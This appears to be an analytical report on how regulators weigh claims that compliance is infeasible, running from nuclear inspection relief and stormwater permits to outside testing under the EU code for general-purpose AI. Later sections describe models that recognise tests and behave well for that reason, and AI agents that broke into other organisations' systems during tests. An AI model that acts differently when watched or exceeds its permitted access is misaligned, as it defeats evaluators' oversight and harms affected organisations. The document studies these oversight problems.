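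Before granting relief for a plant's difficulty, the NRC must also find that relief will not endanger life or property and is in the public interest, "giving due consideration to the burden upon the licensee". It should therefore deny relief to a plant that has a real obstacle but a dangerous weld. A file that the NRC released in 2024, *Forwards safety evaluation & technical evaluation rept re request for relief*, records that the agency granted relief for examinations that were impractical and denied it where the staff could not make the necessary findings.

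A plant that could comply, but only with great difficulty, must use a different process. It must propose an alternative and show either that the alternative is acceptably safe or that compliance would cause hardship "without a compensating increase in the level of quality and safety", in the NRC's words. Treating hardship and impossibility as separate claims stops a plant from presenting an expensive inspection as an impossible one.

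The regulation also requires a plant to try to comply before claiming impracticality, and to base the claim on the limits it met. Relief lasts for only one interval. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, the NRC accepted that the shape of a nozzle prevented a complete examination of one steam generator weld, but it authorised the alternative only for the second ten-year interval. The plant had to address the question again in the third, when a smaller probe might exist.

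Requiring plants to attempt an examination before claiming it is infeasible delays the decision. Millstone's reactor had been running with partly examined welds before the NRC ruled on them, and refusing relief can't add coverage to an inspection interval that is over. The system also depends on plants to request relief. The NRC once had to send them a notice about misreadings of the rule, including the duty to request relief when they could not complete an examination.

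### California asks a panel

In each of these systems, somebody judges one claim at a time, but California's water regulator tried to settle the question of infeasibility once for thousands of sites. Rain washes metals, oil and soil off streets, factories and building sites. Where numerical limits on these pollutants are infeasible, a federal regulation lets a permit prescribe practices instead, such as covering stockpiles. California's permits mostly prescribed practices. The lack of limits had been controversial since the early 1990s, according to the California State Water Board's *Status Update on the Efforts of the Storm Water Panel* (2006).

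The board asked a panel of engineers and water specialists whether limits were feasible. The panel's June 2006 report, *The Feasibility of Numeric Effluent Limits Applicable to Discharges of Storm Water* (Currier, Minton, Pitt et al.), gave a different answer for each kind of site.

| Source of runoff | The panel's answer in 2006 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Enforceable limits not feasible at that time | Permits continued to rely mainly on practices |
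| Factories | Existing data inadequate, so collect new data first | In 2014 the board still lacked the data |
| Building sites | Limits feasible for common pollutants such as sediment | The board set limits in 2009, lost in court in 2011 and withdrew them in 2012 |

CASQA, an association of stormwater managers, summarised the answer for factories as advice to re-examine the data and collect more before setting limits, which is not really a finding of infeasibility. But the board's 2014 permit, reproduced in Trihydro's *California Stormwater Workshop Handouts*, again called numerical limits "infeasible", for "lack of sufficient information". Earlier permits had required factories to sample their runoff but not to submit the results to a statewide online database, and much of the data the board could analyse was of poor quality.

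The D.C. Circuit had faulted EPA for the same mistake over brick and ceramics kilns, but California's regulator had a panel's advice on how to avoid it and eight years to follow that advice. The 2014 permit did finally require factories to report electronically. Some numerical limits followed in 2020 for factories draining into certain polluted waters.

The building-site limits failed for a different reason. The panel had said that limits were technically feasible, but builders persuaded a state court that the board had not adequately supported the numbers it chose. When a panel finds only that a limit is feasible in principle, the regulator still has to prove that 500, for example, is a better limit than 700.

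The panel's report was also not binding. Environmental groups cited it to demand limits for building sites, while industry lawyers told the board that a general shift to numerical limits would be unwarranted. In November 2006 a California appeal court, in a decision reproduced by ELR, upheld a permit that set no numerical limits on chemicals in the runoff from Navy sites on San Diego Bay. The regulator could have imposed such limits, but the court did not require it to.

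### How the judges compare

| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | High on its own site | None | Immediate | Poor |
| An expert it hires | High | Weak if the company chooses | Days or weeks | Poor unless the rule fixes the questions |
| The regulator | High if it has specialists | Good, but open to political pressure | Months | Good while policy holds |
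| A standing panel | High | Good if members have no clients in the industry | Months at first, then quicker | Good |
| A court | Low, borrowed from witnesses | High | Years | Good on law, poor on engineering |

The low marks for self-certification have the strongest evidence behind them, which comes from the German reviews of chemical dossiers in which companies had judged their own exceptions. The Gujarat experiment supports the mark for hired experts and suggests that the remedy is to change who picks and pays them. The question of who should pick and pay also arises for the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies.

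The evidence on regulators is thinner and mixed. The NRC has specialists who question requests for relief and sometimes refuse them, but a few files aren't enough to show how often it grants relief that it should have denied. EPA had specialists too, but its view of what oil companies can feasibly do changed more than wells and pipelines did. That view shifted between 2016 and 2020, became stricter in 2024 and may soon loosen again. A company that doubts the rule will last has a reason to claim infeasibility and wait.

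The record supports the courts' marks for speed and consistency. Dun-Par's litigation went from the commission to an appeals court and back, and two appeals courts still word the test differently. The low mark for expertise is based mostly on reasoning, since nobody seems to have compared judges' findings on feasibility with what engineers later achieved.

The ratings for a standing panel rest almost entirely on reasoning. California's panel disbanded after answering one set of questions, which is partly why nobody made the board collect the missing data. A permanent panel could have asked for the data a year later. It could also publish its answers, so that a plant with an awkward nozzle could see what happened to an earlier plant with the same problem. But in a small industry, long-serving members will probably have worked for the companies whose claims they judge, or hope to. A panel would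 also be slow and expensive for a claim about a single pump, where an assigned engineer with a short list of required questions would probably be enough.

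## Outside evaluators in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to have outside evaluators test its most capable models before release. If it can't find suitable evaluators, it may release a model without outside testing. The company decides whether it searched properly, and a regulator can review that decision later. EU chemicals law similarly lets companies judge their own reasons for omitting a toxicity test.

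### A voluntary code and a binding law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI across many industries. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means models so capable that they could cause harm on a very large scale. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, but gives few details about how.

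Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

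The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a company to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal news site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Enforcement for older models starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Commission says it still prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

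### Two ways to release a model without outside testing

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk. The chapter lists four that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

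The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, keep information adequately secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. They must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The developer must give them enough time and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

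A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Only the second exception concerns infeasibility, because a developer relying on the first is claiming that outside testing is unnecessary.

| Question | Similarly safe model | Failed search |
|---|---|---|
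| What triggers the exception? | Test scores no higher than the reference model's, and no known reason to expect materially more risk | No appointment, despite an early search and prompt notice to the evaluators identified |
| Who proves it? | The developer gives a justification | The developer gives a justification |
| Who judges it? | The developer, then possibly the AI Office | The developer, then possibly the AI Office |
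| What happens instead? | Internal assessment, with lighter reporting | Internal evaluation, with an allowance for the added uncertainty |
| When does it end? | Up to six months after the reference model loses its status | No fixed date |

Neither exception needs approval in advance. The developer gives its reasons in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer must then explain in an interim report why the risks are acceptable and state whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release the model, but it doesn't have to give its reasons for not using them. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives those reasons.

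The developer clearly bears the burden of production. It is less clear who bears the burden of persuasion, because the chapter asks for "a justification" and sets no standard of proof. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. If the evidence about the developer's search for outside evaluators were evenly balanced, the developer would probably escape the fine, whereas a company would lose under EU chemicals law.

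The reporting requirement may also have a gap. Measure 7.4 of the chapter requires a justification if "no independent external evaluator was involved". A developer might hire a firm to test for cyberattacks but find nobody to test for manipulation. Because an evaluator was involved, Measure 7.4, on a literal reading, would not require the developer to explain the missing test. If the AI Office noticed the omission, it could still ask about it, because developers must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments.

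### Similar to what?

The exception for similarly safe models works much like read-across between chemicals. The developer must run short benchmarks of general and risk-relevant abilities, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The exception doesn't apply if the developer foresees a materially different way for the harm to occur or knows of a difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The developer can disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

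A new flagship model will seldom qualify for the exception, because developers usually release one when it outperforms its predecessor. The exception is more useful for smaller, cheaper versions of an existing model. This seems sensible, since repeating every outside test on a weaker version would take up evaluators' time and probably reveal little.

The weak point is the reference model, which the chapter does not require outsiders to have tested. Any model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model must have gone through the chapter's full risk assessment, but this could have happened without outside evaluators if the developer's search for them failed. The developer could then use that model as the reference to exempt its next model from outside testing too.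 The Basel Committee blocked a comparable chain for funds that invest in other funds.

The chapter seems to prevent longer chains of similarly safe models. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it was similar to another has not completed the full process, so it should not become a reference model itself. Otherwise small gains could accumulate. If each of ten models scored 2 percent higher than the last, the tenth would score about 22 percent higher than the original reference model.

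If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped. This depends on somebody noticing the problem, but the exception cuts off much of the information that could end it. A developer whose model is similarly safe for every identified risk does not have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release for any risk that the exception covers.

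### What counts as a search

To rely on a failed search, a developer must have made "early search efforts" and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The chapter's only example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Allowing another 20 business days for the tests brings the minimum to about eight weeks, not counting the time to choose evaluators and agree contracts. The chapter doesn't define "early", but the word should stop a developer from announcing a call two weeks before release and then claiming it had too little time.

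The larger problem is that a developer can search widely but offer terms that nobody will accept. It might pay too little, provide too little computing power or insist on a restrictive confidentiality agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, summarised the exception as applying when a developer can't secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts". That would be a better rule than the actual one, which requires an effort to find evaluators but not to reach an agreement with them. A separate part of the appendix requires adequate access and resources for evaluators, so the AI Office could argue that a developer that didn't offer these hadn't genuinely searched.

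The chapter does not list the records that a developer must submit. Useful records would include the text and dates of the call for evaluators, the terms offered, the names of all applicants and why each was not appointed. An official could check these by phoning the applicants, but a general statement that no suitable evaluator came forward would be nearly impossible to test.

A developer whose search for outside evaluators fails must "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This is a very mild conservative default. The chapter sets no multiplier like the one in the Basel fund rule, and it allows developers to express risk in words. A developer can therefore give a risk the same "moderate" rating it would have given after outside testing, provided it adds a paragraph about uncertainty.

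The chapter is stricter about computer security than about outside evaluators. A developer that departs from a listed security measure must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective, and explain how it does so. But if the developer searches for outside evaluators and fails to find them, it doesn't have to replace them with anything equivalent, such as a separate internal team that reports to the board.

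The exception has no expiry date, but whether it still applies can come up again when developers update their reports. They must generally do this every six months for their most capable models, based on a full risk assessment that is subject to Appendix 3.5. They can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so it is unclear whether they must repeat the search for evaluators. There is a better safeguard after release. Under Measure 3.5, a developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, even if its search before release failed. Outsiders should therefore be able to test the model eventually, though the public will already be using it.

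### How the drafts changed

The first draft, from November 2024, would have required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Because the regulator itself could have been a tester, a developer would have found it hard to claim that nobody was available. But the word "sufficient" left much to interpretation.

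The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. One covered independent external assessment, with an exception for sufficiently safe models. The drafters had replaced the code's performance indicators with tighter reporting commitments. An indicator could have specified how many evaluators a developer must approach before giving up on finding one.

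The final version of the chapter has ten commitments, but outside testing before release no longer has its own and is covered in an appendix on model evaluations. The scope is also narrower. The March draft covered outside assessments of systemic risk, which include more than model evaluations. Under the final text, the developer can judge the overall risk itself and ask outsiders only to run tests.

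CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected that the March draft still included external risk assessments that the Act did not require. A month earlier, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had complained of "unworkable and technically unfeasible requirements" in the code, a claim of infeasibility about the code as a whole. In mid-2025, a group of AI experts instead urged the Commission to require third-party testing and hire far more safety staff.

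These groups may not have had equal access to the drafters. For the third draft, the European Commission promised dedicated workshops to model developers and to representatives of EU governments. The chairs planned to invite civil society organisations, and companies that use the models, to additional workshops. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the process favoured large technology companies.

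It isn't clear who asked for the exception for developers who search for a qualified outside evaluator and fail to find one, and it may not have been the developers. Few organisations could do these evaluations in 2025. An absolute requirement would have let a handful of busy evaluators delay any release, and might have pushed developers to hire unqualified ones. These are good reasons for some exception, but they don't justify one with so few conditions.

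### Proof elsewhere in the AI Act

The Act itself places the burden on developers more firmly. It presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies.

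Under Article 52, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" when it notifies the Commission about the model. If the developer does not demonstrate its case, the Commission must reject the arguments and the strict rules apply. The developer therefore has the burden of both presenting arguments and proving its case. Below the threshold, the Commission must make the case for designating a model as posing systemic risk.

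This presumption is a conservative default based on computation, which developers can calculate, so there is little to dispute until someone seeks an exception. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. In a statement accompanying the safety chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to create a "rapid and reliable" way for developers to contest the presumption. Otherwise the Commission could spend much of its time on claims about fairly ordinary models.

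A developer that has not signed the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its measures with those in the code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Meta has not signed the code, so this applies to all its general-purpose models.

A company that doesn't sign the code formally has more to prove, but it might have an easier time with outside testing, because it never agreed to Appendix 3.5 and so doesn't need an exception from it. The Act's introductory text mentions "internal or independent external testing", and a company could argue that internal testing is enough. The AI Office appears to disagree. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes outside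 evaluators as a key element of assessing systemic risk and traces this to Article 55 of the Act, though that article does not mention them. If the Commission fines a non-signatory over this, the EU courts may have to decide whether internal testing is enough.

### Lighter duties in the United States

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind. The framework advises them to choose ways of measuring their risks, starting with the most significant, and to document properly any risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured".

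With that phrase, NIST treats an organisation that can't measure a risk the same as one that prefers not to. Neither has to prove anything, and nobody reviews the explanation. NIST also rejects a conservative default, stating that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. This is logically correct, but it doesn't tell an organisation what to do while the risk remains unmeasured. NIST does suggest tracking risks that are hard to assess with current techniques, which could lead an organisation to notice when a better method appears.

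California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is binding. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

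A developer can comply with the California law by disclosing that no outsider was involved, without claiming that outside evaluation was infeasible. The main sanction for this choice is possible embarrassment. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach.

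The American laws have one advantage over the EU code, which is that Californians can find out whether outsiders tested a model, though not necessarily the reasons if none did. In the EU, the AI Office receives those reasons, but developers have to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, "external evaluation" and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).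 The AI Office has therefore begun to ask about external evaluation, the subject of Appendix 3.5, though its questions are not public.

The best-known cases concern a different issue, the break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic into other organisations' computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026. According to Constantin, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent both requests for information. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, but the Commission says it is still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

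Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. If they are right, the AI Office may find it hard to police how developers run tests before release. The exemption should matter less when an outside evaluation is missing, because developers must have that evaluation done before they put the model on the market. Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can ask whether anybody carried it out.

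The most useful guidance so far concerns who qualifies as an evaluator. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. It chose the workshop participants partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models and systemic risks. The office published its current views in the workshop report on 21 October and noted that they may change.

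A strict standard for independence would make it more plausible that a developer had searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, because many experienced evaluators have worked for the large developers and the AI Office could disqualify them. But a public list of evaluators that met the standard would make the exception harder to abuse. If the list contained a dozen names, a developer that had appointed none of them would have to explain why in each case. The participation of 19 organisations already makes it difficult to claim that no qualified evaluator exists, though some may be too busy or fail the independence test.

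The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's source code and internal parameters, and require the developer to disable logging that would reveal the experts' activity. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on a draft in April, called the independence criteria relevant but comparatively narrow and weak. The power to appoint experts still weakens a developer's claim that it could not find an outside evaluator, because the Commission could find one itself.

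The AI Office has limited capacity to do this. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to an article by Pisonero Hernández for the news service Agence Europe. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. The current safety staff must also read Model Reports, follow up on incidents and judge claims from developers whose models exceed the computing threshold.

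No developer appears to have announced using either exception in Appendix 3.5, and the Commission has not reported any such use. This is weak evidence that no developer has used one, because a developer can justify an exception in a confidential report and need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

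## Numerical estimates of AI risk and the tests that stop working

Under the EU code, a developer can call a model's risk "moderate" without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought experts together to discuss a more rigorous approach. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025) summarizes the discussion and proposes an order in which developers should try different methods.

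A risk tier is a category that sets in advance which precautions a model needs. For example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might put a model in an acceptable tier, and a 5 percent chance in an unacceptable one. The developer therefore has to measure the risk well enough to know which tier applies.

| Method | When a developer should use it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimate | Whenever someone can model the risk | The chance of a given number of deaths or amount of damage |
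| Scenarios | When numbers are impossible or far too uncertain | A judgement of how much of a described disaster has already come about |
| Capability tests | When scenarios are impossible too | A score for what the model can do |

The Basel Committee similarly ranks methods for measuring funds, but a bank usually pays more with each step down the ranking, until it reaches the 1,250 percent weight. A developer that moved down the Oxford list would usually save money, because capability tests are fairly simple and most developers already run them.

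Caputo and colleagues ask for criteria for choosing between numerical and qualitative methods but don't supply any. They also don't say who would have to prove that a numerical estimate is impossible, or who would judge the claim. One of their reasons for abandoning numbers is "unacceptably large error bars", but they don't specify how large is unacceptable, or to whom. They argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept, and warn that competition tempts companies to cut corners.

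The proposed safety buffers come closest to assigning a burden of proof. The less accurately a developer can measure a risk, the wider the margin it would have to leave below the next tier. In the higher tiers, it would need stronger proof to narrow that margin. Suppose a tier's limit is a 5 percent chance of serious harm and the buffer is 3 points. A model with an estimated risk of 3 percent would go into the tier above, because the buffer brings its total to 6 percent. This would reward developers for measuring better, but the buffer can't be applied when a developer says no estimate is possible, because there is no number to add it to.

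### Putting numbers on AI-assisted hacking

Caputo and colleagues considered cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical estimates of risk, because victims already report many attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to make such estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Many of these researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes risk management for AI, and three also worked on the Oxford memo.

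They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable hacking organisations. For each kind, the expected yearly loss is

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is $20 million. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to $101 million. If each of the raised numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the $101 million estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four, giving a range from about $25 million to $400 million.

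Murray and colleagues first estimated the numbers for attackers without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then showed experts increasingly difficult tasks from two standard hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could complete them. Each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the chance that the truth lay between them. After a group discussion, the experts estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from their ranges to produce a distribution of losses.

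This took a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of answers for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do the hardest tasks in the benchmarks. Expected losses from phishing by amateurs rose most. The estimates fell for elite espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to their method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

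The researchers could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against smaller firms. The two groups' probabilities were within 6 percent of each other on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The final results differed even more, and the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The humans' uncertainty also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The average loss in their estimates was above the range containing the middle half of outcomes, because a few very bad possibilities accounted for much of it.

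Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but argue that publishing them is worthwhile because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. This seems right, since an estimate that AI would double the number of ransomware groups is easier to challenge than the word "moderate". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also argues for numerical thresholds, because developers need to know when they are approaching one, even if the measurement is uncertain.

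The best evidence would come from experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. Murray and colleagues call such studies costly and in some cases practically infeasible, since nobody could run a realistic one on elite spies. Their argument is convincing for spies but not for phishing. In 2024, Fred Heiding, a co-author, had already tested AI-written phishing emails on volunteers, about half of whom clicked the link. A claim that experiments on AI-assisted hacking are infeasible in general would therefore be too broad.

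### Loss of control and other hard cases

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it, is harder to estimate than hacking, which has a long history from which to calculate a baseline. Nobody has a record of serious harm from AI systems that escaped control. Caputo and colleagues note that the possible outcomes vary so much that severity is difficult to quantify. They regard damage to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative.

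SaferAI's researchers are more optimistic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general method behind the hacking study, aims to cover all four risks in the EU code, including loss of control. Most of its examples come from hacking, where the researchers have tested the method most. Applying this method to loss of control is therefore better described as not yet tried than as impossible.

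Researchers can always get a numerical estimate of AI risk by asking people for one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years on current trends. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but it is still high enough to suggest that the experts may not have considered their answers together.

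Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent for a similar question asked of the audience at a Harvard event. The comparison is rough because the audience had chosen to attend and the wording differed slightly. Neither survey helps a developer decide whether to release a particular model, because both concern AI as a whole.

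Some developers and regulators prefer a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence to place in such an argument about hacking. They found this challenging, though the attempt helped improve the argument. Part of the difficulty is that small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps all being true, and each is 95 percent certain, the conclusion is only about 60 percent certain.

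People can produce numbers for most AI risks, so the better objection is that the numbers are too uncertain to use. Whether that is true depends on the decision. Suppose a government would tolerate up to $1 billion a year in extra losses from a model. It could decide using an estimate of $10 million to $400 million, because the whole range is below the limit, even though the top is 40 times the bottom. It couldn't decide using an estimate of $500 million to $2 billion, where the top is only four times the bottom, because the limit falls inside the range. A developer that calls an estimate too uncertain should therefore have to show the range, just as a farm that can't value its animals reliably must give a range for their value if possible.

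### How developers' policies score

Few developers' published policies come close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

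The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally stated in terms of probability and severity. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 28 percent on risk analysis. If one company appoints a senior risk officer, others can hardly call that infeasible. On risk analysis, no developer has gone far enough to weaken the others' claims of infeasibility. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may still be under development.

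These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. SaferAI chose the criteria and favours numerical estimates, so a researcher who thinks such estimates are premature would presumably give the companies higher marks.

### Tests that no longer give an answer

Most developers instead rely on capability tests, the last resort in the Oxford memo. These tests have also developed problems as models have improved.

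A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that the test barely distinguishes between them. Developers have mostly used capability tests to rule out danger. If a model fails basic virology questions, it probably can't help anyone make a virus. If it passes them all, the developer learns much less, since answering questions is far easier than working in a laboratory.

Saturation doesn't fit any of the usual meanings of "infeasible", because anyone can still run the test quickly and cheaply. But a top score puts only a lower bound on a model's ability and gives little information about how much more the model can do. Industrial boilers had a similar problem at the other end of the scale, where dioxin readings too faint to trust put only an upper bound on emissions.

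Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If researchers run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour, they can be about 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar situations (3 divided by 1,000). But suppose the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason. Then only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3 percent. The researchers may not know which 100 those were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

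Studies with human volunteers are harder to saturate, but they can take longer than the time between model releases. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it said that a laboratory trial it had supported was ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company released new versions of its leading general-access model in June, September and November that year. The difficulty is real, but developers partly create it by choosing their own release dates.

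### From automated tests to a staff survey

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that can automate AI research, because very fast progress could threaten international security. The company used to check whether a model had reached this threshold by giving it automated research tasks. By February 2026, its Claude Opus 4.6 model had saturated most of them, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the risk was very low.

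METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this decision in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). According to the review, the most important question put to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent gave the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

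Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant, but METR found no sign of similar checks on the answers that implied low risk. Four then changed their answer to the lowest option, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but METR (2026) objected in its original review that this counted a missing response as a negative one. METR saw no evidence of strong pressure on the employees, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to rule the higher danger level in or out.

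METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. In its March review of the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, METR (2026) also said that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Public use provides reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a new model.

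Anthropic chose and interpreted the survey. It also kept a general right to veto METR's review but did not exercise that right. METR finished the review on 27 April. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced almost three weeks earlier. Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in the automated suite, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release).

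Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what replaced the tests. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anthropic did not run the old research tasks, saying they no longer counted for much in its decision. It relied mostly on the daily experience of employees who worked with the model, and who did not think it was close to replacing them. It also used an index of general ability, measures of how fast its research was progressing, and a new test called CoBench.

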